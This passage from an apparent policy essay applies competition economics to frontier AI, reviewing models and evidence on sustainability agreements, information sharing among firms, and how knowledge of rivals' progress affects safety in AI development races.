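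Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, discuss both cases and model the effects of such agreements. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in making their products more sustainable, which makes buyers willing to pay more, and then how much to produce. The firms may coordinate on either choice, both or neither.

Suppose buyers would pay up to 60 more than the running cost for the first unit, and a firm can raise what they will pay for its product by v if it spends v². An extra unit from one firm lowers the other's price by half as much as it lowers its own. The model then gives these results:

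| What the firms decide together | Each firm's investment (v) | Each firm's output | Each firm's profit | Consumers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.3 | 30.5 | 666 | 1,396 |
| Investment only | 11.4 | 28.6 | 686 | 1,224 |
| Output only | 20.0 | 26.7 | 667 | 1,067 |
| Both | 12.0 | 24.0 | 720 | 864 |

Firms that plan their investment together invest less. Part of the return on investment comes from taking the other firm's customers, and firms that maximise their joint profit don't count that as a gain. When firms coordinate only output, they invest more. The cartel gives more of the output to whichever firm has the more attractive product, so each invests heavily to get a larger share. In this example, this investment uses up nearly all the extra profit from the cartel.

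This is awkward for authorities, which tend to allow agreements on sustainability and forbid agreements on output, but it is a weak case for output cartels. In the 2017 model, consumers gain from an output cartel only if the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap. *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022) lets the investment affect running costs too, and finds that the output agreements that would benefit consumers are unprofitable, so firms wouldn't form them. It also cites an earlier result that such agreements always harm consumers when there are more than two firms, as there would be in a cartel of four AI developers.

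Whether the theory applies to AI safety depends on who benefits from the spending. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes or is harder to hijack. If developers agreed on how much to spend on these improvements, they might well agree to spend less. An output cartel might spend more on them, but it would have the same reason to spend more on anything else customers will pay for, including capability, so it could speed up the race that supporters of restraint want to slow.

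The result for joint investment reverses, so that firms invest more when they decide together, if one firm's investment raises the other's sales enough. In the example, this happens when an investment that adds 1 to what buyers will pay for one firm's product adds more than 0.25 to what they will pay for the other's. If it adds a full 1 to both, each firm invests 14.1 when they decide separately and 53.3 when they decide together. The same reversal occurs in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of research. It probably also applies to investment in preventing a disaster that would turn the public against every AI company.

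Some safety work benefits only people who don't buy the product. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, firms invest only because buyers will pay more, and the welfare calculation excludes benefits to non-buyers. If customers would pay nothing extra for an AI model that is less likely to help someone start an epidemic, these firms would spend nothing on reducing that risk, whether or not they coordinated. An agreement could increase this kind of spending only if developers had another reason to care, such as fear for their own lives or the threat of regulation.

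European competition law normally requires that an agreement leave the affected consumers no worse off. In the model, this requirement cuts each firm's investment under the output cartel from 20.0 to 15.3, which is less than firms invest when they compete. An authority could instead count benefits to everyone, but Schinkel (2023) warns that the more widely it counts them, the smaller the environmental improvement firms need to justify a price rise. The danger would be greater with AI, since a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole population, could seem to justify almost any price.

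### Taxes, liability and regulation

If restraint is worth having, a government might be able to get it without letting rivals coordinate at all. In the Cournot example with h at 5, a tax of 3.25 per unit would bring sales down to the best quantity, 7. (The tax can be lower than the harm because four Cournot firms already hold back some output.)

| With harm of 5 per unit | Competition | Cartel | Tax of 3.25 |
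|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 9.6 | 6 | 7 |
| Price | 2.40 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Consumers' surplus | 46.08 | 18 | 24.50 |
| Firms' profit | 23.04 | 36 | 12.25 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0 | 22.75 |
| Harm to outsiders | 48 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 21.12 | 24 | 24.50 |

The cartel's total is nearly as high as the tax's, but the money goes to different people. Under the tax, the government could repay buyers everything they lose and still have revenue left over, while the firms' profit falls by almost half. Companies therefore have a good reason to prefer an agreement, even if they sincerely want to reduce the harm.

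A tax on AI sales would miss the main danger for the same reason a cartel would. Governments could regulate the danger directly, for example by requiring every developer to pass certain tests before release. Developers could still undercut each other on price. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by being first to market. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products costly in established industries.

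They doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and in 2019 neither could regulators. Companies can move to countries with looser rules. Liability also works poorly for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion risked causing $5 trillion of damage, the threat of lawsuits would make it take into account at most a tenth of the harm.

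Limits on computing power or other resources can also reduce safety. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which giving developers more resources sometimes improves safety, especially when there are few developers, because they can put more into safety as well as capability.

The strongest reply to the case for government action is that the action may come too late. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability levels, but saw no sign in June 2026 that one was imminent. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 64-fold during a two-year legislative process. A law that compensates victims afterwards doesn't help if the harm is irreversible.

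But private agreements can be slow and weak too. Developers would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, and they would need a way to verify that everyone had stopped. Askell and colleagues note that the American nuclear industry's body for inspections and shared safety practices has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this is probably because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions.

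Developers could also agree to restrain themselves until a law was ready. Schinkel suggests asking whether an anticompetitive agreement is necessary to move an industry to a better outcome, and whether it is still necessary once the industry has reached it. A temporary pause could pass both tests, and buyers would be safer if it had a fixed end date. But a fixed date would make the pause harder to sustain. In the final month, a developer that broke the agreement would have no further months of cooperation to lose, and rivals who expected that would have less reason to hold back in the month before.

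## How much has sharing raised prices in practice?

If sharing information barely affected prices, AI developers could share a great deal for the sake of safety at little cost to buyers. We can't tell from theory alone whether sharing raises prices, because a firm can use the same figures to plan its output or to police its rivals. Economists have run laboratory experiments, in which they pay students to run imaginary firms, and have studied real markets where the flow of information changed. Most of this research concerns the prices of stable, familiar products such as petrol, and none of it concerns the exchange of safety findings or capability levels.

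### Seeing what rivals did

Stigler's theory suggests that sellers collude more easily when they can see each other's sales. *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998) tested this idea with 96 students in Berlin, each running one firm in a four-firm market for 40 rounds. In half of the markets, students learned only their rivals' total output or average price. In the other half, they also saw each rival's choice and profit.

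Where firms chose quantities, the price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. A cartel would have sold 49.5 units in total, and ordinary Cournot firms 79.2. In the last 20 rounds, groups of students who saw only totals sold an average of 82.6 units, and groups who saw everything sold 91.6. The extra information cut the price from about 17 to about 8.

The students probably copied whoever was earning the most. As long as the price is above cost, the top earner is the firm that sells the most, so copying it raises output and lowers the price. When firms set prices for differentiated products, the extra information lowered the average price from 45.2 to 41.3, but that difference could be due to chance.

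Huck and colleagues had only six groups for each version of the experiment. Demand also never varied, so students who knew total output could already tell that somebody was overproducing, and the extra data only showed them who. Stigler worried about sellers who can't tell cheating from bad luck. A 1998 experiment by Davis and Holt comes closer to that situation because its sellers could offer secret discounts. Freitag, Roux and Thöni report in *Communication and Market Sharing* that prices and profits were higher when later sales figures revealed some of the discounts.

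AI developers might copy each other's successes in the same way. If they saw a rival make large profits by selling a cheap model in high volume, they would probably launch cheap models too. But they would need to know the rival's profit on each model, which list prices and usage charts don't show.

### Agreeing on what to do next

Freitag and colleagues compared the effects of sharing past sales data with those of discussing future plans. Groups of three students sold in three identical markets for 20 rounds. Some groups saw what each rival had sold in each market, while others saw only totals. Halfway through, some groups also had a single three-minute chat, in which they could make non-binding promises. The price would be 20 under ordinary Cournot competition and 38 under a perfect cartel.

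| Average price in the last ten rounds | No chat | One chat |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw only totals | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| Students saw each rival's sales | 23.7 | 34.1 |

Among students who saw only totals, the chat raised the price by 12. Without a chat, seeing individual sales figures raised it by about 2, which could be chance. In a variant with four markets, where three firms couldn't take one market each, the sales figures had a statistically significant effect, but only in groups that hadn't talked. As in the Berlin experiment, students who saw only totals could already tell that somebody had cheated, so the design probably understates how much individual sales figures help firms that can't otherwise detect cheating.

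Most of the groups that talked reached an agreement, and most of those agreements lasted until the final rounds, when members had little left to lose by cheating. The chats worked mainly when every member explicitly agreed to a plan. A developer that reads about a rival's plans in a blog post hasn't agreed to anything, so the results of this experiment apply better to meetings between developers than to what they publish.

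Cooper and Kühn found that players were even more likely to agree on prices when they could renegotiate, as Fonseca and Normann (2012) note in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*. Theorists had suspected that talk might instead undermine the threats to punish cheating that worked so well in Cooper and Kühn's experiment. If firms can talk again after one of them cheats, they may prefer to forgive it and start over, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep to the agreement.

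Fonseca and Normann tested how the effect of talking depends on the number of firms. Students playing the firms set prices for identical products that cost nothing to make and would sell at any price up to 100. Each group first played without talking, then with a minute of chat before every round.

| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
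| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Talking raised the price most with four firms. Two firms could keep prices fairly high without talking, while six or eight found it harder to collude even when they could talk. In theory, eight firms shouldn't have been able to collude at all. The condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n requires a discount factor of at least 0.875 for eight firms, but the chance of another round, which serves as δ here, was only 0.83 after the 20 guaranteed rounds. The condition is therefore a rough guide to whether people who can talk will collude.

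Prices also stayed high after the talk stopped. Four-firm groups that chatted only in the first half of the experiment still averaged a price of 67 in the second half, while groups that never chatted averaged less than 6. There were only six groups of each kind, and prices varied a lot between them, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If AI developers behaved similarly, an authority that stopped their meetings after they had discussed prices might not bring prices back down.

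Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) found in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that with Cournot competition, the gain from talking kept growing up to six firms. The gain therefore does not always peak at four firms, but in both experiments four firms gained more from talking than two did.

Public statements seem to raise prices less than conversation does. Fonseca and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Harrington and others in which free conversation brought prices close to the monopoly level. Non-binding price announcements had a moderate effect, and only when there were two firms.

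Students in these experiments risked no fines, and in the price-setting experiment they knew exactly which price was best for the group. AI developers would have to work out which prices suited firms with different models and costs. This would make a deal harder to reach, but it would also increase their need to talk.

### Publishing prices for everyone

The best-known case of price transparency raising prices comes from Denmark. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe it in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (2005), drawing on their 1997 study with Albæk. In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual ready-mixed concrete makers actually charged in three regions. It had heard rumours of large secret discounts and hoped that buyers who knew about them would push prices down. Within six months of the first publication, average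 prices rose by 15–20%, although inflation was only 1–2% a year and input costs were stable or falling.

Suppliers can transport ready-mixed concrete only 20 or 30 kilometres, so just four firms competed around Aarhus. Their prices differed widely at first, but after a year of publication they had become similar. The firms had also mostly stopped giving large individual discounts.

Overgaard and Møllgaard conclude that the authority had helped the firms detect cheating. That is a plausible explanation for why discounts disappeared and buyers paid more, but there is another possible one. Once prices were public, a firm that gave one customer a discount could expect the others to ask for it too, so each firm might have stopped giving discounts without any collusion.

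Overgaard and Møllgaard cite two studies which found that American rail freight rates also rose after Congress made railways disclose their contracts.

The Danish concrete case is a reasonable argument against publishing what large customers pay for AI models, because frontier developers can also negotiate those prices in private. It is less relevant to list prices, which are already public. The comparison is also weaker because AI models change much more from year to year than concrete does, so the price of last year's model is a poor guide to what the next one should cost.

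In 2012 Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. Regions joined at different times between March and July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compared regions that had joined with those that hadn't, and found that the website raised stations' margins by 9% on average. Publishing prices can do less harm, or even some good, if buyers use the information.

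Luco also had records of where people searched for petrol prices on a phone app. Margins rose least where people searched most, and fell in some of those areas. People searched more in richer areas, so poorer drivers bore more of the cost.

The evidence from Chile is stronger than the Danish evidence because Luco had data from before and after publication began, whereas the Danish study used only prices from after. But the Chilean price survey covered only about a tenth of the stations in Santiago, and the app records missed people who went straight to the website. All regions had joined by July, so those that had joined could be compared with those that hadn't for only a few months.

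Luco explains that studies elsewhere have found mixed results. When Italian motorways put up signs showing the prices at nearby stations, margins fell by 20%. Prices at Israeli supermarkets fell several months after the government made the stores publish them online. Two studies of South Korean petrol stations reached opposite conclusions about whether smartphones, which made published prices easier to check, raised or lowered margins.

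Sellers may also take years to learn how to use public data. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to report the next day's prices to the government each day. According to Luco, they needed twelve years to learn to coordinate effectively. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used 15 years of prices to trace the shift to coordination, which took about three years once it began. The largest firms led price rises and experimented with prices until the others knew what to expect. Someone who studied only the first five years would probably have concluded that the policy was harmless. AI developers are unlikely to have twelve years with the same products and rivals, although they may learn faster.

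### Sharing prices only with rivals

Until 2016 the five largest petrol retailers in Melbourne sent the price at each of their stations to a company called Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes, and in return could see each other's prices. Drivers had no access to the data. The Australian competition authority alleged that retailers used the service to propose price rises, check whether the others followed and punish those that didn't. Coles, one of the five, left the service in April 2016 after a settlement.

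Competition fell, although the authority had expected it to increase. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that margins rose after Coles left. In a 2023 version of the study, Byrne and colleagues estimated the rise at 5.9 cents a litre for Coles and 3.4 cents for its rivals, roughly half of their earlier margins.

The reason seems to be that the settlement put Coles at a disadvantage but didn't hide its prices from the other four retailers. Informed Sources sent people to record the prices at most of Coles's stations every day. Coles could no longer see the other retailers' prices as quickly or completely, and it began to change its own prices less often than they did.

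Byrne and colleagues explain this with a model of two firms at opposite ends of a road. Suppose both earn a margin of 8 cents a litre when they set their prices at the same time. Each serves half the customers, so each earns 4 cents per litre sold in the whole market. If one firm has to set its price first and the other can see it before responding, the first does best to raise its margin to 12 cents, because it knows the second will raise its own to 10. The first keeps three-eighths of the customers and earns 4.5 cents per litre sold in the whole market, while the second gets the rest and earns 6.25.

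The pattern in Melbourne was similar. Coles raised its prices the most and lost a third of its market share. Its daily profits rose by only 4%, while its rivals' rose by between 38% and 77%, according to estimates in the 2023 version.

These profit estimates depend on a model of how drivers choose stations. The margin estimates are reliable only if nothing else important changed when Coles left. Byrne and colleagues found no mergers and few station openings or closures at the time, and crude oil prices were stable. Two of the economists had worked on the case for the authority, and a third for 7-Eleven, one of the retailers.

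The study compares equal sharing among five retailers with unequal sharing, but never with no sharing, so the higher margins don't show that the original service was harmless. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, argue that removing a single member may not be enough to disrupt coordination on an information-sharing platform.

AI developers could have a similar imbalance if three of them shared data and a fourth stayed out but kept publishing its prices. But the effect on list prices would probably be smaller than in Melbourne. Petrol stations change their prices every day, so a retailer that reacts slowly stands out. Most AI developers keep a model's list price unchanged for as long as they sell it, so they are already committed to it.

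### Telling investors about the future

Airlines may have coordinated by talking to investors in public. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, searched American airlines' quarterly calls with financial analysts for mentions of "capacity discipline", the industry's phrase for limiting the number of seats on sale. Legacy carriers, the older national airlines, had brought it up in 54% of their calls since 2002, according to a summary in ProMarket.

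Aryal and colleagues found that airlines offered about 2% fewer seats on a route when every legacy carrier there had discussed capacity discipline in the previous quarter. For comparison, legacy carriers changed their seat numbers by an average of 3.7% on similar routes without such talk. Fares were also higher when airlines talked this way.

Airlines didn't cut seats on routes where they had no competitors, or where all but one of the legacy carriers had talked about discipline. This suggests they weren't just telling investors about cuts they would have made anyway. An airline also didn't cut seats when all its legacy rivals on a route had talked about discipline and it had stayed silent, so it's unlikely that airlines were simply learning about weak demand from each other's calls.

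Aryal and colleagues add that firms have no reason to share news about demand unless they intend to coordinate. This part of the argument is weaker because it doesn't hold for firms that compete on price. The airlines also chose when to talk, so the study can't prove that the talk caused the cuts. But any other explanation would have to fit all of these patterns.

The airline study is probably the closest of the market studies to AI. A few large airlines make non-binding public statements about future capacity, ostensibly for investors. AI executives make the same kind of statement when they say that the industry should build data centres more slowly or release models less often. However, airlines can monitor each other more easily, because they can see which flights their rivals have on sale, whereas AI training is hard to observe.

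### Agreeing on the rules of trade

Firms can also raise prices by agreeing on how they do business instead of what they charge. The Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners in the 1920s and 1930s, raised prices this way without ever fixing prices, output or market shares. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) use detailed notes on its weekly meetings to explain how.

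The members standardised their business practices so that price cuts would be easier to spot. If every refiner has to offer the same delivery and payment terms, for example, none can hide a discount in those terms. At their meetings, the refiners interpreted the rules and decided whether anybody had cheated. They also explained unusual moves to each other in advance so that nobody would mistake these for cheating. Such explanations would have prevented many of the accidental price wars in Green and Porter's model.

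The notes record how a cartel worked from week to week, which price data can't show. But they come from a single cartel and can't show how much lower prices would have been without it. Colluding was also easier for the refiners than it would be for AI developers, because the refiners' sugar was nearly identical.

The Institute is still a useful warning about standards. If AI developers all reported their safety tests in the same format, customers and regulators could compare the results more easily. But if they also adopted the same contract for large customers, with the same volume discounts and service guarantees, each could more easily notice when a rival had offered a customer a better deal.

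### Why the results differ

The market studies differ in who could see the information and in what it was about.

| Market | Who could see the information | What it was about | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Everyone | Prices actually charged | Prices rose 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Everyone | Current list prices | Margins rose 9% on average |
| Melbourne petrol | Large retailers only | Current list prices | Margins rose by about half when one retailer left |
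| American airlines | Everyone | Future capacity | Seats fell 2% on affected routes |
| American sugar | Members of the Institute | Terms of sale and suspected cheating | Prices rose, by an unknown amount |

Information seems to have the largest effect when it reveals something that firms could previously hide. Danish concrete makers had been giving secret discounts, which publication exposed. The students in Berlin had no such secrets, because they already knew their rivals' total output. This difference probably explains much of why detailed data made the students' markets more competitive and the Danish market less so.

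Buyers can offset the effect of sharing on prices if they react quickly enough. Italian drivers could act on a sign at the next petrol station. Danish builders could in principle have used the published prices to bargain, but the concrete makers adjusted their prices first. Customers of AI companies can compare list prices in seconds, but evidence from Azure and OpenRouter suggests that few switch quickly for a lower price, which makes them more like the Chilean drivers who didn't search.

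The chats in the laboratory probably raised prices more than old sales figures did because firms that have never colluded first need to know what the others will do. The Danish concrete makers raised prices without discussing their plans, but there were only four of them around Aarhus, and each could see from the published prices what the others were willing to charge.

The number of sellers probably matters too, but its effect is hard to measure from the market studies, because each covers one industry and the industries also differ in their products, their buyers and the information that sellers shared. The laboratory evidence is clearer. In experiments with three or more firms, the students playing the firms usually ended up close to ordinary competition when they couldn't talk, and often came close to a perfect cartel when they could. Frontier AI has about as many leading developers as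 those experiments had firms.

Economists also found several of these cases because an authority already suspected that the sellers were colluding. A data exchange that had no effect on prices would be less likely to attract an investigation or leave detailed records. The typical exchange therefore probably raises prices by less than these cases suggest.

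## Does knowing how far rivals have got speed up or slow down releases?

Most of that evidence is about prices, but AI developers also compete on when they release models. A developer with a nearly finished model has to decide whether to launch it now or test it for another two months, and the best choice depends partly on how far its rivals have got. It might take longer if it learns that they are behind, or launch sooner if it learns that they are close. Economists and political scientists have modelled both reactions.

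### When a close rival makes a team take risks

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by being less careful. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

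A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). When µ is large, skill matters more than giving up safety, which can add at most 1 to a team's score.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its AI would fail 10% of the time, so its overall chance of success would drop slightly.

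If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. The stronger team wins, with an average capability of 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. To overtake the leader, the weaker team has to set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap. It can't do that if the leader's safety level is no higher than the gap, so the leader sets its safety level equal to the gap, or to 1 if the gap is larger than 1.

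For example, a leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 if it knows nothing about its rival. If it learns that the rival is at 1.25, it has to cut its safety to 0.25 to stay ahead. If it learns that the rival is at 0.5, it can raise its safety to 1. Good and bad news are equally likely, but good news can raise safety by only 0.25, while bad news can lower it by as much as 0.75. Across all possible pairs of teams, public information raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%.

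The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Four teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

When skill matters a lot (µ = 10), letting teams see each other's capabilities makes disaster about seven times as likely. Teams that know just their own capability take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team rarely wins. With information about their rivals, two strong teams also take risks if they are closely matched.

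When enmity and µ are both low, public information is safer than private information. A team that values a rival's success half as much as its own has less reason to take risks to overtake that rival, so a leader that knows the gap can set its safety level at twice the gap.

With four teams, which is closer to the frontier AI market, it barely matters whether capabilities are public, and the number of teams matters far more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a related 2026 result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

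### When the leader might lose anyway

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their players are two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning. If m is 20, the same lead gives it an 88% chance, so cutting corners is much more tempting.

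If two states with an enmity of 1 know they are equally far along, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is below 2. The chance of disaster is 50% at m = 4 and 90% at m = 20. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that are equally far along would take no precautions.

Publishing capabilities therefore leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, and to cut corners if they turn out to be close. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals stay fairly careful, so the reduction in competition outweighs the corner-cutting and openness is safer. In the main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m passes about 6. The formulas for a race without luck give a disaster risk of about 49% in that example whether or not capabilities are public, so the case for secrecy isn't overwhelming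 even in very decisive races.

Both models imply that close rivals race hardest and that states or teams would be safest if they didn't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues present openness as usually dangerous, except at low enmity and low µ, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be dangerous only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This is closer to AI, where several companies release models. The risk is higher in these races because each state benefits less from its own caution and because the loser tends to be the weaker and less careful state.

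The paper's historical examples fit the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but offered no proof. American officials thought they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, proved that the Soviets had a working technology, and the United States, which was close behind, launched its own satellite four months later. Cold War governments had many other reasons to act as they did, so these cases illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it.

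For AI, the important unknown is how decisive a lead would be. The lead has changed hands repeatedly since 2024, and the companies that lost it have stayed in the market, so an ordinary release probably isn't very decisive. But a developer would act as if m were high if it expected the first company with a much more powerful system to stay ahead for good. Learning that a rival is close would then give that developer a strong reason to test less.

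### What people do when they can see the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple version of such a race. Each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

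Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, and the groups facing 60% and 90% did not differ significantly. The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In the fullest statistical models, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had done so.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind took more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their preregistered predictions. Because every player could see the opponent's progress, the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made the race safer. It does suggest that a developer would respond to news that a rival had skipped safety tests, as well as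 to news about the rival's capability.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI language models play the same game. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so simulations with AI players may poorly predict how AI company leaders would behave.

### Finding out that something is possible

In the race models so far, everybody knows that the technology can be built. In real research, a developer may not know whether an idea will work, and a rival's success can show that it does.

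*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) showed that when a rival succeeds at an early stage of research, a firm falls behind but also learns that the problem is probably easier than it thought.

Suppose a developer is trying a new training method. There is a 50% chance that the method can work, and if it can, each month of research has a 10% chance of success. A month of research costs 1 and success is worth 25. After four months of failure, the developer puts the chance that the method can work at just below 40%. Another month would then return slightly less than it costs on average, so the developer gives up.

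If a rival now announces that the method works, the developer no longer doubts it. Each further month of work has a 10% chance of success, so resuming is profitable as long as coming second is worth more than 10. If the rival has already taken most of the market, coming second may be worth less than 10, in which case the developer stays out.

News of failure slows research. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, found that firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, and so spend less on research or leave the race. Firms that shared news of their failures would grow pessimistic sooner. In the example, two developers that told each other about every failed month would give up after two months without success instead of four. This could prevent a lot of wasted effort, but they might also abandon a safety technique that would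 have worked in the third or fourth month.

A firm can learn even from a rival that publishes nothing. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2003) models two firms that each have their own rough idea of how promising a project is and can see only whether the other is still working on it. If one drops out, the other learns that its rival was probably pessimistic. An AI developer that closed down a line of research would send a similar signal if rivals noticed its staff moving to other projects.

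In Choi's model, firms cannot hide their successes. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) allows them to and reaches a different result, in which firms reveal an early-stage success only if it comes soon after the race begins. Later, they have a reason to hide it, because a discouraged rival may be close to giving up and an announcement could bring it back into the race. Choi offers a related explanation for why firms sometimes shelve an invention instead of launching it.

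Organizers of prize contests face the same trade-off. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir point out that news of competitors' progress shows everyone whether a project is feasible but can also discourage those who are behind.

AI developers respond to news of rivals' progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A rumour contains no method or test results, so developers can speed each other up even if they withhold all technical detail.

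### A warning is also news of progress

A developer that warns about a dangerous capability also reveals that its own model probably has it. Ding gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, but it had been running the programme since February, so the timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the expansion. Anthropic had also published benchmark results with the warning, which gave rivals direct evidence of the model's capability.

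Ding's model leaves out such direct evidence. In the model, a developer finds verified evidence of danger and decides whether to publish it, and a rival then decides whether to speed up its research. A published warning makes speeding up less attractive, because an accident would hurt the rival too. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the warning also suggests that the developer is ahead, which makes speeding up more attractive if the rival can still catch up.

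Suppose speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the developer is advanced and 2 if it isn't. The downside is 4, plus another 2 in accident risk once the danger is confirmed. After a confirmed warning, the rival speeds up only if it thinks the developer is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Suppose 60% of developers with a dangerous finding are advanced. If they all published, the rival would put the likelihood at 60% and speed up after every warning.

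Developers don't all publish, because an advanced developer loses more when a rival speeds up to catch it. Suppose an advanced developer loses 4 points when this happens and any other developer loses 2. Suppose also that giving a warning is worth 2 points to the developer, and that the effort of preparing one is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 points. Developers then publish 12 of every 100 dangerous findings. Half of the 12 come from advanced projects, and the rival speeds up after three of the 12.

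If a government subsidy doubles the value of a warning to 4, developers publish 24 warnings, twice as many as before, and the rival speeds up after 12 of them, four times as many as before. Half the warnings still come from advanced projects, so an official who looked only at the warnings could not tell that the race had intensified.

Voluntary warnings still make accidents less likely on balance if the developer's only reward is having other people fix the problem. The developer suffers from a chase as well as from any accident, so it would publish only if the fix reduced the risk by more than the chase increased it. With a subsidy, a developer may publish for the money even when the warning raises the risk overall. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel to public warnings can greatly reduce the number of chases per public warning.

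The result depends on the rival having a chance to catch up with the developer. If the rival had no chance, the same warning would discourage it.

### Holding back a finished model

Developers that have already finished their models may react differently to news that a rival is close. Suppose two developers have each finished a model but not released it. While both wait, each earns 10 a month from its older models. If one releases alone, it earns 16 a month until the other matches it after k months. After that, each earns 8 a month, because they compete for the same customers with models that cost more to run.

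With a monthly discount factor δ, waiting for good is worth

10/(1 − δ)

and releasing now is worth

16 × (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + 8 × δ^k/(1 − δ)

Waiting is at least as good if 10 ≥ 16 − 8δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ 0.75

This is the earlier condition for price collusion among four firms, except that the time it takes to match a release replaces the time it takes to notice a price cut. With δ at 0.95, waiting is worth 200.

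| Months until the rival matches (k) | Value of releasing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | Wait |
| 3 | 183 | Wait |
| 5 | 196 | Wait |
| 6 | 202 | Release |
| 12 | 234 | Release |

The developers can delay releases without communicating, as long as each could match the other within five months. Customers then get better models later than they otherwise would. Nothing in the game makes the developers spend the extra time on testing, so they may be delaying only for profit even when they appear cautious.

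Launches are public, so k is mostly the time a rival needs to get its own model ready. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its rival is ready, and the rival could match a release within a month if it is but would need a year if it isn't. The developer then waits only if it thinks the rival is at least 51% likely to be ready. It may therefore hold back a release if the rival proves it is ready, but will go ahead if it learns the rival is a year behind.

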